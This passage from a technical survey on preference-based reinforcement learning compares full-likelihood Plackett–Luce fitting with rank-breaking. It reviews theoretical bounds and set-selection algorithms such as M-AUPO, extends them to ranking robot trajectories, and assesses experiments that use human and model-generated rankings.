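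Suppose trajectories A, B and C have weights 4, 2 and 1. The full likelihood uses the Plackett–Luce probability of the ranking A, B, C, which is 38%. Rank-breaking instead multiplies the three pairwise probabilities, $2/3 \times 4/5 \times 2/3$, and gets 36%. Its products for the six possible rankings add up to only $37/45$, because the other $8/45$ is the probability it gives to cyclic answers, such as A over B, B over C and C over A.

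Rank-breaking still finds the right weights if it has enough data. Under Plackett–Luce, the chance that a ranking places A above B is $\theta_A/(\theta_A+\theta_B)$ whatever else is in the set, so each pair taken alone follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Rank-breaking's only false assumption is that the pairs are independent. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), which trains robot-control policies on rankings from a vision-language model, similarly describes rank-breaking as keeping the data but discarding the joint structure of the ranking.

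Rank-breaking loses only a modest amount of information. For equally good options, the Fisher calculation shows that a ranking of five carries as much information as 5.4 duels when the learner fits the full likelihood, and 5.0 when it uses rank-breaking. For a ranking of ten, rank-breaking keeps 87% of the information, and the share never falls below 75%, however long the ranking. A more common mistake is to trust the error bars from software that treats the ten pairs from a ranking of five as ten independent duels, which makes the standard errors about 30% too small.

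Rank-breaking also assumes less about the evaluator, since it needs only the pairwise orderings to follow Bradley–Terry, while the full likelihood needs the whole pattern of picks to fit its model. Suppose the set of A, B and C also contains A′, a copy of A that the evaluator always ranks next to A. Rank-breaking still correctly gives A twice the weight of B. The full likelihood gives A about 2.7 times the weight of B, because A′ coming before B counts as further evidence that this kind of option is better.

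### Guarantees for a fixed collection of rankings

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyse both methods for data that someone has already collected. The data consist of $T$ questions, each with $k$ answers and a ranking of them. Let $\Sigma$ be the average of $(\phi_i-\phi_j)(\phi_i-\phi_j)^\top$ over all pairs in all the rankings, which records how well the data cover each direction of feature space. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the full-likelihood estimate satisfies

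$$\|\hat{\mathbf{w}} - \mathbf{w}^*\|_{\Sigma+\lambda \mathbf{I}} \le C\sqrt{\frac{k^4 e^{8BW}\,(d+\log(1/\delta))}{T} + \lambda W^2},$$

where $C$ is a constant and $B$ and $W$ again limit the features and the weights. The bound for rank-breaking has the same form, but with $(2+e^{2BW}+e^{-2BW})^2$ in place of $k^4e^{8BW}$, so $k$ does not appear in it explicitly.

By these bounds alone, rank-breaking looks better and there is no reason to collect long rankings. The full-likelihood error bound grows like $k^2$, so it is 25 times larger for rankings of ten than for duels. Zhu and colleagues think this dependence on $k$ is probably loose, and they show that the full likelihood is the more efficient method as $T$ grows. In simulations with three random features, $k=4$ or $k=9$, and between 10 and 500 rankings, the full likelihood had the smaller error, and its advantage was larger at $k=9$.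 The difference matters in practice because InstructGPT, the OpenAI language model that popularised training on human rankings, used rank-breaking.

When the data are fixed, a policy can be poor even if the weights are estimated well. An option that rarely appears in the data may have a badly overestimated score, and a policy that picks the highest estimated score will then choose it. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four actions in which this policy has an expected shortfall of at least 0.1, however many comparisons the data contain. They propose pessimism, which rates each policy by the lowest value that any weights in the confidence set would give it. In the same problem, the pessimistic policy's shortfall shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$.

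When the learner can collect new feedback, another remedy is to collect it on the options whose estimated scores are uncertain. For duels, Zhu and colleagues suggest comparing the pair whose feature difference the data cover worst. LPbRL chooses policies in a similar way.

### Why earlier bounds got worse as rankings got longer

Two other groups studied learners that choose their own queries. Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) consider a list of questions that each come with a fixed set of $k$ answers. Thekumparampil and colleagues (2024) consider a single list of $N$ items, from which the learner picks $k$ to show at a time. *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (Lee, Yi and Oh, 2025) compares the two groups' bounds on prediction error and gives both as order $e^{W}k^3 d/\sqrt{T}$ (with features scaled so that $B=1$). Increasing $k$ from 2 to 10 makes these bounds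 125 times larger, even though a ranking of ten items compares every pair among them.

The deterioration comes from the proofs, not from the rankings. Bounding the estimation error requires an upper limit on the noise in one answer and a lower limit on the information in it. When the evaluator picks the best of ten equal options, the information about any one pair has weight $1/10 \times 1/10 = 1/100$, compared with $1/4$ in a duel. There are 45 such pairs, so the whole pick has weight $45/100$, as much as 1.8 duels. A proof that keeps only one pair uses just the $1/100$, and its bound gets worse as $k$ grows. A proof that lets the errors in all the pairs add up in the worst possible way overstates the noise.

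Experiments support this explanation. When Lee and colleagues ran DopeWolfe, the algorithm from Thekumparampil and colleagues, on synthetic data, its performance improved with $k$, even though its bound worsens as $k$ grows.

### How M-AUPO chooses a set

Lee and colleagues' algorithm is M-AUPO (Maximizing Average Uncertainty for Preference Optimization). In each round, it receives a question drawn from an unknown distribution, shows between 2 and $k$ of the $N$ candidate answers, and observes a full ranking of those shown. After $T$ rounds, it returns a policy that gives the answer with the highest estimated score. The goal is a small suboptimality gap, the expected difference in score between the best answer and the policy's answer. Unlike regret, this gap doesn't penalise bad answers shown during the $T$ rounds.

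The rank-breaking version scores a candidate set $S$ by

$$f_t(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i<j \,\in S} \sigma'\big(\langle \phi_i-\phi_j, \hat{\mathbf{w}}_t\rangle\big)\,\|\phi_i-\phi_j\|^2_{\mathbf{H}_t^{-1}}.$$

The matrix $\mathbf{H}_t$ records the evidence from earlier rankings, much as $\mathbf{V}_t$ does in LPbRL, so the squared norm is large when two options differ in a poorly tested direction. The factor $\sigma'$ gives less weight to pairs whose order the learner can already predict. For example, a pair with an estimated score difference of 3, where the better option wins 95% of the time, counts less than a fifth as much as an even pair.

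$f_t$ divides a sum over all pairs by the number of options. Pairs grow faster than options, so larger sets usually score higher. M-AUPO builds the set greedily, starting with the highest-scoring pair and repeatedly adding the option that raises $f_t$ the most. It stops when it has $k$ options or when every remaining option would lower the score. With 100 candidates and $k=5$, there are about 75 million possible sets of five, while the greedy method evaluates 4,950 pairs and then at most 291 additions.

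The full-likelihood version measures how spread out the features of the remaining options are at each pick, and averages this over the rankings the evaluator might give. Finding the exact maximum is NP-hard in general, and even the greedy method must approximate the average by sampling rankings. Rank-breaking needs no sampling because its score depends only on pairs.

The criterion can favour near-copies, a side effect that Lee and colleagues do not discuss. Suppose that all estimated scores are equal and the options differ in only one uncertain direction, with positions $-1$, $0$ and $1$. The algorithm starts with the pair at $-1$ and $1$, whose squared distance is 4. Adding a second option at $1$ contributes another 4, while adding the one at $0$ contributes only $1+1$, so the algorithm chooses the copy. This makes sense if the evaluator follows Plackett–Luce, because the option at $-1$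 is then compared with a second option that has its own random noise. If the evaluator treats copies as one option, the extra comparison adds little, and the full likelihood may become biased. A designer who expects this behaviour could exclude candidates too close to an option already in the set.

### Updating the weights after each ranking

LPbRL refits all past answers in every round, so each round takes longer than the one before. M-AUPO makes only a few small corrections to its current estimate. In the rank-breaking version, it goes through the pairs of the new ranking one at a time and replaces $\hat{\mathbf{w}}$ with

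$$\arg\min_{\|\mathbf{w}\|\le W}\; \langle \nabla \ell(\hat{\mathbf{w}}), \mathbf{w}\rangle + \frac{1}{2\eta}\|\mathbf{w}-\hat{\mathbf{w}}\|^2_{\widetilde{\mathbf{H}}},$$

where $\ell$ is the loss of that pair and $\eta = (1+3\sqrt{2}\,W)/2$ sets the step size. The first term moves the weights towards a better prediction of the pair, and the second penalises large moves, particularly in directions that earlier answers have tested well. The matrix $\widetilde{\mathbf{H}}$ is $\mathbf{H}_t$ plus the curvature of the new losses, multiplied by $\eta$. The full-likelihood version makes the same kind of correction once per pick.

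The computation per round does not grow with the number of past rounds, and the algorithm stores only a $d\times d$ matrix and the current weights. By Lee and colleagues' count, the rank-breaking update takes more operations than the full-likelihood update by a factor of $k$, because a ranking has more pairs than picks. In practice, rank-breaking was still faster overall because it made choosing the set much faster. For 200 rounds with $k=10$, it took 1.3 seconds, compared with 6.9 seconds for the full likelihood and 331 seconds for DopeWolfe.

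### Why the guarantee improves with k

With high probability, and up to logarithmic factors and powers of $W$, the rank-breaking version of M-AUPO has a suboptimality gap of at most order

$$\frac{d}{T}\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{1}{|S_t|}} \;+\; \frac{d^2 e^{6W}}{T}.$$

If every set has $k$ options, the leading term is $d/\sqrt{kT}$. The full-likelihood version has the same leading term, but its second term is larger by a factor of $k^4$.

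The improvement comes from dividing by $|S|$ in the selection rule. The final policy is wrong when the learner misjudges the difference between the best option and the one it returns. The uncertainty about this pair is at most a constant times $f_t(S_t)$, because the algorithm starts with the highest-scoring pair and adds options only when they do not lower the score. $f_t(S_t)$ is the total information $I_t$ in the set divided by $|S_t|$, so for a given uncertainty about the pair, a larger set must contain more total information.

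As in the analysis of LPbRL, the total information over all rounds is limited to about $2d\log T$, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sqrt{\frac{I_t}{|S_t|}} \;\le\; \sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{1}{|S_t|}}\;\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{T}I_t},$$

which is of order $\sqrt{dT/k}$ for sets of size $k$. Multiplying by the error in the weights, of order $\sqrt{d}$, and dividing by $T$ produces $d/\sqrt{kT}$. The argument needs the selected set to score at least as high as any pair, but not to be the best set overall, which is why the greedy construction is enough.

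Lee and colleagues also prove a regret bound of order $d\sqrt{\sum_t 1/|S_t|} + d^2e^{6W}$ for a variant that always includes the option with the highest estimated score. This regret compares the best available option with the best one shown, so bad options in the set don't add to it. If every episode the learner runs counts toward regret, as in LPbRL, the bound doesn't limit the regret from the other $k-1$ episodes.

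### Removing the exponential factor from the leading term

The bounds for LPbRL and for Zhu and colleagues' estimators contain factors, such as $\kappa$, that grow exponentially with the size of the scores, because the proofs assume the worst case in every round, which is the flattest part of the curve $\sigma$.

Lee and colleagues avoid this by dividing the rounds into two groups in the proof, without changing the algorithm. A round is a warm-up round if some pair of candidates still differs in a very uncertain direction. Each warm-up round reduces the uncertainty, so there can be only about $d^2e^{6W}$ of them. Even if the loss in each is as large as possible, their contribution to the average loss shrinks like $1/T$, which gives the second term of the bound.

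In all the other rounds, the learner knows the score difference between any two candidates to within about 1. The returned option has the highest estimated score, so its true score is at most 1 below the best. The proof needs a steep curve only for the comparison between these two options, and the curve is still steep at differences between 0 and 1, so the constant $(1+e)^2$, about 14, can replace the exponential factor. Lee and colleagues expect that dividing the rounds in the same way would improve the bounds of most existing algorithms for dueling bandits and preference-based reinforcement learning.

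The exponential factor remains, but it has moved to a term that vanishes faster. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the leading term dominates only when $T$ exceeds about $d^2 k\, e^{12W}$. For $d=5$, $k=5$ and $W=1$, that is about 20 million rankings. The theorem therefore describes how performance scales in the long run, but it does not show what happens in the first few thousand queries, which are all that most projects can run.

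### The remaining gap between the bounds

Lee and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can guarantee a gap smaller than order $d/(k\sqrt{T})$. They say in one place that this lower bound matches the upper bound, and in another that it matches up to a factor of $k$, but the two formulas differ by a factor of $\sqrt{k}$. When $k$ rises from 2 to 8, the upper bound falls to half its value and the lower bound to a quarter. Reaching a fixed accuracy would then take a quarter as many queries according to the upper bound, and perhaps as few as one sixteenth if an algorithm could match the lower bound.

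The lower bound is probably the loose one. Its proof limits the information a single ranking can provide about the weights. Each pick contributes an average over the remaining options, weighted by their probabilities of being picked. The proof replaces each probability with 1, which turns the average into a sum over up to $k$ options. Doing this for all $k$ picks makes the limit grow like $k^2$.

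All the options in the proof's hard problem are nearly equal, so each probability is close to 1 divided by the number of options left. Keeping the probabilities makes the limit grow like $k$ and raises the lower bound to order $d/\sqrt{kT}$, the same as the upper bound. Lee and colleagues do not take this step, so it is a sketch, not a published theorem. But it agrees with the Fisher calculation, in which a ranking of $k$ equal options is always worth fewer than $2k$ duels, and with Saha and Gopalan's finding that top-$m$ answers reduce the number of queries by a factor of $m$, not $m^2$.

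### Experiments with simulated rankings

Lee and colleagues first tested M-AUPO on synthetic data with 5 features, 100 questions and 100 candidate answers per question. They compared three baselines with it:

- DopeWolfe, which they adapted to use the same online updates;
- Uniform, which shows $k$ random answers;
- Best&Ref, which always shows a pair, made up of the answer with the highest estimated score and a random one.

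The results are averages over 20 runs of 200 rounds. M-AUPO improved as $k$ increased from 2 to 3, 5, 7 and 10. At $k=5$, its final gap was about 0.04 with the full likelihood and 0.02 with rank-breaking, compared with 0.08 and 0.07 for the best baseline.

These results come from questions whose answers had skewed features, one of four problem types the group tried. When most answers had features that revealed little about the weights, choosing at random did much worse than M-AUPO. With only one question, DopeWolfe did slightly better than M-AUPO, as expected, since it was designed for that case.

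The limit $k$ on the size of the set stops mattering when it is very large. M-AUPO always showed $k$ answers for $k$ up to 10, but at $k=50$ it showed only about 19 on average with the full likelihood and 22 with rank-breaking.

The second set of experiments used two public datasets, TREC-DL, with 100 candidate answers per question, and NECTAR, with 7. Lee and colleagues took 5,000 questions from each and used a small language model, Gemma-2B, to turn every question and answer into 2,048 features. They ran only the rank-breaking version, for 20,000 rounds and 10 runs, with $k$ equal to 2, 3, 5 or 7. The gap again shrank as $k$ grew. At $k=3$, after rescaling to make the two datasets comparable, M-AUPO's final gap was 0.22 on TREC-DL and 0.17 on NECTAR, compared with 0.29 and 0.21 for the best baselines. On NECTAR with a limit of 7, M-AUPO showed 4.8 answers on average, because adding the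 remaining candidates would have lowered the average uncertainty.

In these experiments, a reward model built on Mistral-7B, another language model, produced the rankings instead of people. It also supplied the scores for measuring the gap. Its scores need not be a linear function of the Gemma features, so the results suggest that the method tolerates some error in the assumed form of the score. But the experiments do not test whether people rank longer lists as reliably as they judge duels.

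The task may also have been easier than it would be with 5,000 equally likely questions, because Lee and colleagues drew the index of each question from an exponential distribution with rate 0.1, which favours the start of the list. If they did not rescale the index, 99% of rounds used one of about the first 46 questions.

Rank-breaking performed better in the synthetic tests and the full likelihood performed better in Zhu and colleagues' simulations, but the two comparisons measure different things. Zhu and colleagues fitted both losses to the same data. In M-AUPO, switching the loss also changes which sets the learner shows, and the full-likelihood version estimated its selection score from only five sampled rankings. Lee and colleagues attribute rank-breaking's advantage to this approximation. For a fixed collection of rankings from evaluators who follow Plackett–Luce, the full likelihood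 is the better choice. Rank-breaking is better when the learner has to choose sets quickly, or when the designer trusts the pairwise model but doubts that the evaluator follows it through the whole ranking.

### Fewer queries can mean more work

All of these gains are per query, and a longer ranking takes more work. An evaluator who sorts eight items by yes-or-no comparisons must distinguish $8! = 40{,}320$ possible orders, which takes at least $\log_2(8!) \approx 15.3$ comparisons on average if every order is equally likely. Going by M-AUPO's bound, rankings of eight should need a quarter as many queries as duels, but at 15.3 comparisons each they take 3.8 times as many comparisons in total. The number of viewings stays the same, because each query has four times as many items. The theorem therefore does not show that rankings save human effort.

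Such bounds ignore constants, and the Fisher calculation is more favourable. The table gives its results for equally good options, counting the information from one duel as 1.

| Options ranked | Information, full likelihood | Information, rank-breaking | Minimum comparisons to sort | Full-likelihood information per comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 4.6 | 0.84 |
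| 6 | 7.1 | 6.4 | 9.5 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 10.6 | 9.3 | 15.3 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 14.1 | 12.3 | 21.8 | 0.65 |

By this measure, a ranking of eight needs about 45% more comparisons than duels that provide the same information, but only 8 viewings instead of 21. The ranking therefore takes less time overall if watching one trajectory takes more than about a third as long as making one comparison. That is likely for robot videos but less likely for short texts, which people can read and compare almost at once.

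Human memory also limits $k$. Zhu and colleagues treat $k$ as a small constant because people struggle to compare many items at once, and they cite Saaty and Ozdemir's recommendation to ask about no more than seven. A designer can choose between duels and longer rankings with a small pilot study. The study would time people on duels and on rankings of four to seven trajectories, fit a score to each set of answers, and compare how well the two scores predict new duels for the same amount of labeling time.

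## Ranking trajectories in environments with dynamics

M-AUPO can show the evaluator any answer on its list. A learner that acts in an environment has no such list, so it chooses policies, runs them, and shows the evaluator the resulting trajectories.

### From listed options to policies

A delivery robot whose policy usually drives smoothly may brake hard for a pedestrian on the one run included in the query. The evaluator then ranks that run, while the learner needs to know how good the policy is on average. LPbRL accounts for this difference in comparisons of two trajectories by using one matrix for trajectories and another for policies. With $k$ policies, each of the $k$ runs has its own deviation from its policy's average.

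There are also too many candidates to list. With 4 actions and 20 steps, there are $4^{20}$, or about $1.1 \times 10^{12}$, action sequences. M-AUPO starts by scoring every pair of candidates, which would be about $6 \times 10^{23}$ pairs here. There are even more policies that choose actions based on the states encountered.

Each additional trajectory requires another episode of $H$ steps. A language model can write another candidate answer in seconds, but a robot has to run the whole episode. If the learner does not know the transition probabilities, LPbRL's bonus for the resulting error also applies to all $k$ policies in the set. However, $k$ trajectories provide $k/2$ times as many observed transitions as a duel between two.

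### A selection step for k policies

*Human-in-the-loop* (Chen, Zhong et al., 2022) proves guarantees for a learner that runs several policies per round and receives a separate comparison for each pair of trajectories. The extension of LPbRL to full rankings below is only a sketch, although proofs support some of its steps.

Fitting the model requires little new theory, because the learner has the features of every trajectory in the set once the episodes are over. It can therefore use the Plackett–Luce estimates and confidence sets that Lee and colleagues analysed for listed options.

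The candidate set $\Pi_t$ can keep its form, with a new multiplier $\gamma_t$ suited to rankings. Let $D_t$ be the largest distance $\|\phi(\pi)-\phi(\pi')\|_{\overline{\mathbf{V}}_t^{-1}}$ between two candidates. If $\gamma_t$ is large enough and $\pi^*$ is still a candidate, every candidate falls short of $\pi^*$ by at most $2\gamma_t D_t$. The average over any $k$ candidates obeys the same limit,

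$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(s(\pi^*) - s(\pi_t^i)\big) \le 2\gamma_t D_t.$$

This follows directly from the argument of Pacchiano and colleagues, so running more candidates doesn't weaken the per-episode guarantee. How fast $D_t$ shrinks depends on the $k$ policies the learner runs and remains unproved.

Suppose $k=10$ and the learner has found the two candidate policies that are furthest apart. It could run each five times and ask for a ranking of all ten trajectories. By the Fisher calculation for equally good trajectories, this ranking carries as much information about the difference between the two policies as 7.9 duels. If the learner instead runs each once and adds eight policies with features halfway between theirs, the ranking carries only as much of this information as 1.6 duels. M-AUPO's greedy rule, applied to mean policy features, would choose the repeated runs if it may select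 a policy more than once.

Repeated runs help only if they differ. In a nearly deterministic simulator, five runs of one policy are near-copies, which can bias the fit.

A full proof would also have to relate the trajectories in each ranking to the mean features of the policies. LPbRL's lemma covers one feature difference per round, not the many overlapping differences in a ranking. The gap looks fixable by summing the differences within each round and treating the sum as one observation.

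### Episodes against answers

Even with a complete proof, longer rankings might not reduce the number of episodes by much. The leading term of M-AUPO's bound is $d/\sqrt{kT}$, so a learner that runs $N = kT$ episodes would have a gap of order $d/\sqrt{N}$ for every $k$. Longer rankings reduce the number of answers needed, but they reduce the number of episodes by a constant factor at best.

The table compares three ways to collect as much evidence about two policies as 100 separate duels provide. It assumes that all trajectories are about equally good.

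| Design | Episodes | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Separate duels, with new runs each time | 200 | 100 duels |
| Rankings of ten, five runs per policy | 130 | 13 rankings |
| Five runs per policy, all 25 cross-policy pairs judged | 40 | 100 duels |

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the design in the last row, with $k$ runs of each of two policies and labels for all $k^2$ pairs. A computer generated those labels from the true reward, with random errors. When a person provides the labels, 40 episodes are enough only if the person judges each pair independently of the others.

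The best design depends on whether trajectories or human labels are scarcer. Chen and colleagues note that new trajectories in robotics can be harder to obtain than labels, which favours reusing each trajectory in many comparisons. Rankings are more attractive when the simulator is fast and the human evaluator has little time.

### Selection rules that avoid the search over policies

LPbRL's rule is hard to carry out even for two policies. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) points out that maximising this kind of distance between policies is computationally intractable even when states and actions are finite, and replaces the search with random sampling.

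In each round, the algorithm fits the weights by logistic regression and then draws a random weight vector from a normal distribution around the estimate. The distribution is widest in the directions that past duels have tested least. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then computes a policy using the drawn weights as the reward. The learner runs this policy and the previous one, and the evaluator compares the two trajectories.

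The regret bound is of order $\sqrt{\kappa d^3 T}$ up to logarithms, which is worse than LPbRL's $\kappa d\sqrt{T}$ by a factor of $\sqrt{d}$ but better by a factor of $\sqrt{\kappa}$. The method requires the score to be a sum of per-step rewards, because ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms need that form. So it cannot handle a preference such as matching the caller's language unless the designer adds the language to the state.

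A natural extension to rankings would be to draw $k$ weight vectors, compute a policy for each, and rank one run of each policy. This would be computationally practical, but the proofs cover only pairs.

Schacht, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design*, choose $k$ policies jointly with a method called ED-PBRL. It assumes known transitions and, in its theory, a score that adds up over steps. It can then describe a policy by how often each state-action pair occurs at each step. With 5 states, 2 actions and 10 steps, that takes 100 numbers per policy, whereas there are 10 billion possible trajectories.

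The evaluator in ED-PBRL picks the best of the $k$ runs at every step, so $T$ rounds produce $TH$ answers. The information in a pick depends on the choice probabilities, which the learner doesn't know before asking. Schacht and colleagues set each probability to $1/k$, which makes the information in one pick

$$\frac{1}{k^2}\sum_{i<j}(\phi_i-\phi_j)(\phi_i-\phi_j)^\top,$$

where $\phi_i$ is the feature vector of the state that run $i$ has reached. They average this over the states the policies visit, and derive a concave objective for finite environments, so a solver can find the global optimum. The approximation is reasonable when the options are varied and similarly attractive, but less so when one is clearly best.

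ED-PBRL chooses all its policies before it collects any feedback. Its guarantees cover the error in the estimated weights and the convergence of the optimisation. They do not bound regret, and the method may choose informative policies that perform poorly. In experiments on personalising an image generator, ED-PBRL needed fewer queries than random selection.

### Fresh runs or stored trajectories

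The learner can also build queries from trajectories it has already stored. It knows their features exactly and can list the trajectories. For example, 200 stored trajectories form 19,900 pairs, few enough for M-AUPO's greedy rule. Another query requires no new episodes. But the learner can't ask about behaviour that is missing from the store, and trajectories from early, poor policies may reveal little about the difference between two good policies.

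If the goal is to minimise regret, the learner has reason to query fresh runs of policies that may still be the best, because performance in every episode counts and a good candidate performs reasonably while the learner tests it. If only the final policy matters, the learner can store trajectories from deliberately varied behaviour, including bad behaviour, and then query the most informative sets.

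Schlaginhaufen and colleagues give one variant for low regret and another for a good final policy, both using fresh runs. The first samples weights around the current estimate, while the second samples them around zero, so it explores without favouring policies that look good. The second variant's regret can grow linearly in $T$, but the policy it returns has a suboptimality gap of order $\sqrt{\kappa d^3/T}$, up to logarithmic factors.

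They also combine fresh runs with stored queries. The learner runs pairs of policies without requesting labels until the potential information, measured by the determinant of the feature matrix, has grown by a fixed factor $1+C$. It then selects pairs from this batch for labelling, and stops once the labels provide as much information as labelling every pair in the batch once would. There are about $d\log T$ batches, and evaluators can answer all the queries in a batch in parallel. The regret bound increases by a factor of $\sqrt{1+C}$.

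In a simulated pole-balancing task with synthetic preferences, this version performed best and needed far fewer queries than the versions that labelled every pair. This reduction isn't guaranteed, since in the worst case achieving regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ requires a number of queries proportional to $T$. Selecting sets of trajectories to rank from each batch would be a small change to the algorithm, but its effect on the regret bound is unproved.

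### Ranked lists in control and robotics

*Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019) compares rankings with winner-only answers on a driving simulator and a lunar-landing game, with 25 queries each. Ranking three or five options led to faster learning than choosing the best of the same number, and ranking three did as well as choosing the best of five. This fits the Fisher calculation, in which a ranking of three is worth 2.3 duels and a winner from five is worth 1.6.

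Later systems built rankings from ordinary duels. *Sequential Preference Ranking for Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2023) takes short trajectory segments from a store and reuses one segment from earlier duels in each new duel. As a result, $N$ duels involve $N+1$ segments instead of the $2N$ that separate duels would involve.

The better of the two variants compares each new segment with the best one so far. If the new segment wins, the method also records it as better than all the earlier segments, without further queries. In a random order, the $n$th segment wins with probability $1/n$ and adds $n-1$ pairs, and otherwise it adds one, so its comparison adds $2(1-1/n)$ pairs on average. Ten answers yield about 16 pairs, and long sequences approach two pairs per answer. The other variant compares each segment with the one before it and approaches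 1.39 pairs per answer.

Compared with separate duels, the variant that keeps the best segment raised average reward by 29.0% in simulated locomotion and average success rate by 25.0% on Meta-World, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks. Hwang and colleagues also report gains with human evaluators and on a real robot arm.

The additional pairs follow from the direct answers by transitivity, so they add no evidence and can help only by changing how the reward model trains on those answers. They can also multiply mistakes. If the evaluator mistakenly prefers a poor segment that appears 50th in the sequence, the method may record up to 49 wrong pairs. The theory assumes an evaluator who always prefers the segment with the higher reward.

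*Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2024) builds longer ranked lists from a fixed collection of trajectories. The evaluator only says which of two trajectories is better, or that they are equal. Because the list is sorted, binary search can rank a new trajectory against 16 others with at most five answers. Trajectories far apart in the list probably differ more than neighbours, so the list also indicates the strength of preferences.

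LiRE, a method by Choi and colleagues, outperformed earlier methods on a new dataset, in tests with 500 and 1,000 answers on Meta-World tasks. Besides using a ranked list, it replaces the exponential in the Bradley–Terry formula with a linear function. When Choi and colleagues tested the two changes separately, both improved performance, so the ranked list accounts for only part of the gain. LiRE also did better than the method of Hwang and colleagues, which builds shorter lists. Since the data are fixed, the results don't show which new episodes a learner should run.

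### When listwise labels did not help

*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (August 2026) uses a vision-language model to produce a complete ranking in one answer. After each new trajectory, GPT-5.6 Luna ranks four random groups of three, four or five stored camera frames. The reward model learns from these rankings, and the robot policy learns from the reward model. Each run had 100,000 steps, including a warm-up without labels.

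The table gives final success rates in percent, averaged over five runs, with standard errors. The two pairwise methods labelled four pairs per trajectory. RL-VLM-F, an earlier system, uses two model calls per pair, one to analyse the images and one to choose between them.

| Labels and fit | Drawer Open | Door Close | Button Press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rankings of 3, Plackett–Luce | 74 ± 11 | 40 ± 16 | 22 ± 6 |
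| Rankings of 4, Plackett–Luce | 86 ± 4 | 48 ± 19 | 41 ± 18 |
| Rankings of 5, Plackett–Luce | 81 ± 10 | 54 ± 13 | 26 ± 6 |
| Rankings of 3, rank-breaking | 83 ± 3 | 44 ± 19 | 36 ± 13 |
| Rankings of 4, rank-breaking | 84 ± 9 | 52 ± 16 | 45 ± 8 |
| Rankings of 5, rank-breaking | 89 ± 7 | 47 ± 22 | 7 ± 4 |
| Pairs, one call each | 89 ± 5 | 39 ± 21 | 38 ± 16 |
| Pairs, RL-VLM-F | 92 ± 5 | 39 ± 16 | 28 ± 12 |
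| True reward | 86 ± 10 | 100 ± 0 | 88 ± 8 |

A ranking of five trajectories gives ten pairs, so the listwise methods had up to ten times as many pairs from the same number of queries. They still showed no consistent advantage. On Drawer Open, both pairwise methods had higher average success than any Plackett–Luce version. On Door Close, rankings of five did better on average, but the difference is small compared with the errors. The abstract's claim that some ranking size is competitive in every task relies on picking the best of three sizes after seeing the results.

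Keeping the full likelihood didn't clearly help either. Of nine comparisons between Plackett–Luce and rank-breaking, only Button Press with rankings of five was significant before correction ($p = 0.045$), and correcting for the nine tests raised the $p$-value to 0.405. With only five runs per method, a moderate benefit could easily have gone undetected.

Reducing the queries to one ranking of three frames per trajectory cut Plackett–Luce's model calls from 728 to 182, but it also lowered average success on Drawer Open from 74% to 49%.

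The study also does not test the ranking of whole trajectories. A single frame can show that a drawer is open, but not whether the robot opened it smoothly. Adding a frame to a query does not require more episodes. Random selection may have produced groups that were hard to order or uninformative.

### Offering a set at every state

*Combinatorial Reinforcement Learning with Preference Feedback* (Lee and Oh, 2025) also studies a learner that chooses sets and observes preferences, but the preferences are between items rather than trajectories, and there is an underlying reward. At every state, the learner offers a set of items, as a recommender system does, and the user picks one or none, with Plackett–Luce probabilities. The pick determines a numerical reward and influences the next state, and the learner tries to maximise total reward over $H$ steps. For example, a streaming service might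 find that junk videos attract viewers today but drive them away later.

The value of offering the set $S$ in state $s$ is

$$Q(s,S) = \sum_{a \in S} P(a \mid s,S)\, q(s,a),$$

where $q(s,a)$ is the expected reward from pick $a$ and everything that follows, and $S$ includes the option of picking nothing. Suppose items X and Y and picking nothing are equally attractive, with values 1, 0.4 and 0. Offering X alone is worth 0.5, while offering both is worth $1.4/3$, or about 0.47, because Y draws choices away from X.

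The learner must estimate both the choice probabilities and the item values. Many algorithms explore by overestimating whatever is uncertain. But overestimating an item's attractiveness can make a set look worse, for instance when picking nothing would lead to the best future. Lee and Oh's algorithm, MNL-VQL, therefore switches between high and low estimates of attractiveness, depending on the estimated values. It finds the best set by linear programming, which avoids checking every combination.

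For environments with linear structure, the regret over $T$ episodes is of order $(d + d_{\text{lin}})\sqrt{HT}$ up to logarithmic factors, where $d$ is the number of features in the choice model and $d_{\text{lin}}$ is the number that describe the environment. Lee and Oh call this regret near-optimal in the published abstract, and a lower bound of the same order supports that description.

This bound doesn't apply to ranking trajectories. A user's pick changes what happens next, while an evaluator who ranks finished trajectories doesn't change them. Lee and Oh's learner also observes rewards directly, so it uses choices to predict the user's behaviour and doesn't have to infer the goal from them. Offering $k$ items takes one step of one episode, but collecting $k$ trajectories to rank takes $k$ episodes unless the learner has already stored them.

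The two problems would differ even if the learner observed no rewards. *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs* (2025), which studies comparisons between two actions at each state, notes that these are a different kind of feedback from comparisons of whole trajectories, with no direct reduction between the two. An episode with a choice at every state yields $H$ answers, each tied to a particular state, while a ranking of finished trajectories yields a single answer that covers all their steps.

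## Checking whether a reward fits, and choosing a goal when none does

The methods so far assume that a hidden score produces the evaluator's answers. A designer who doubts this needs a way to check it and, if it fails, another definition of the best policy. Both problems already arise when queries compare two trajectories, so this section considers only duels.

### From Bradley–Terry to any preference function

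Suppose an evaluator prefers a to b with probability 0.7 and b to c with probability 0.6. The stronger our assumption about the evaluator, the more we can infer from these two numbers about the probability that the evaluator prefers a to c.

| Assumption | Probability of preferring a to c |
|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | Exactly 0.78 |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | At least 0.7 |
| Weak stochastic transitivity | At least 0.5 |
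| A Condorcet winner exists | At least 0.5, unless some fourth option beats all three |
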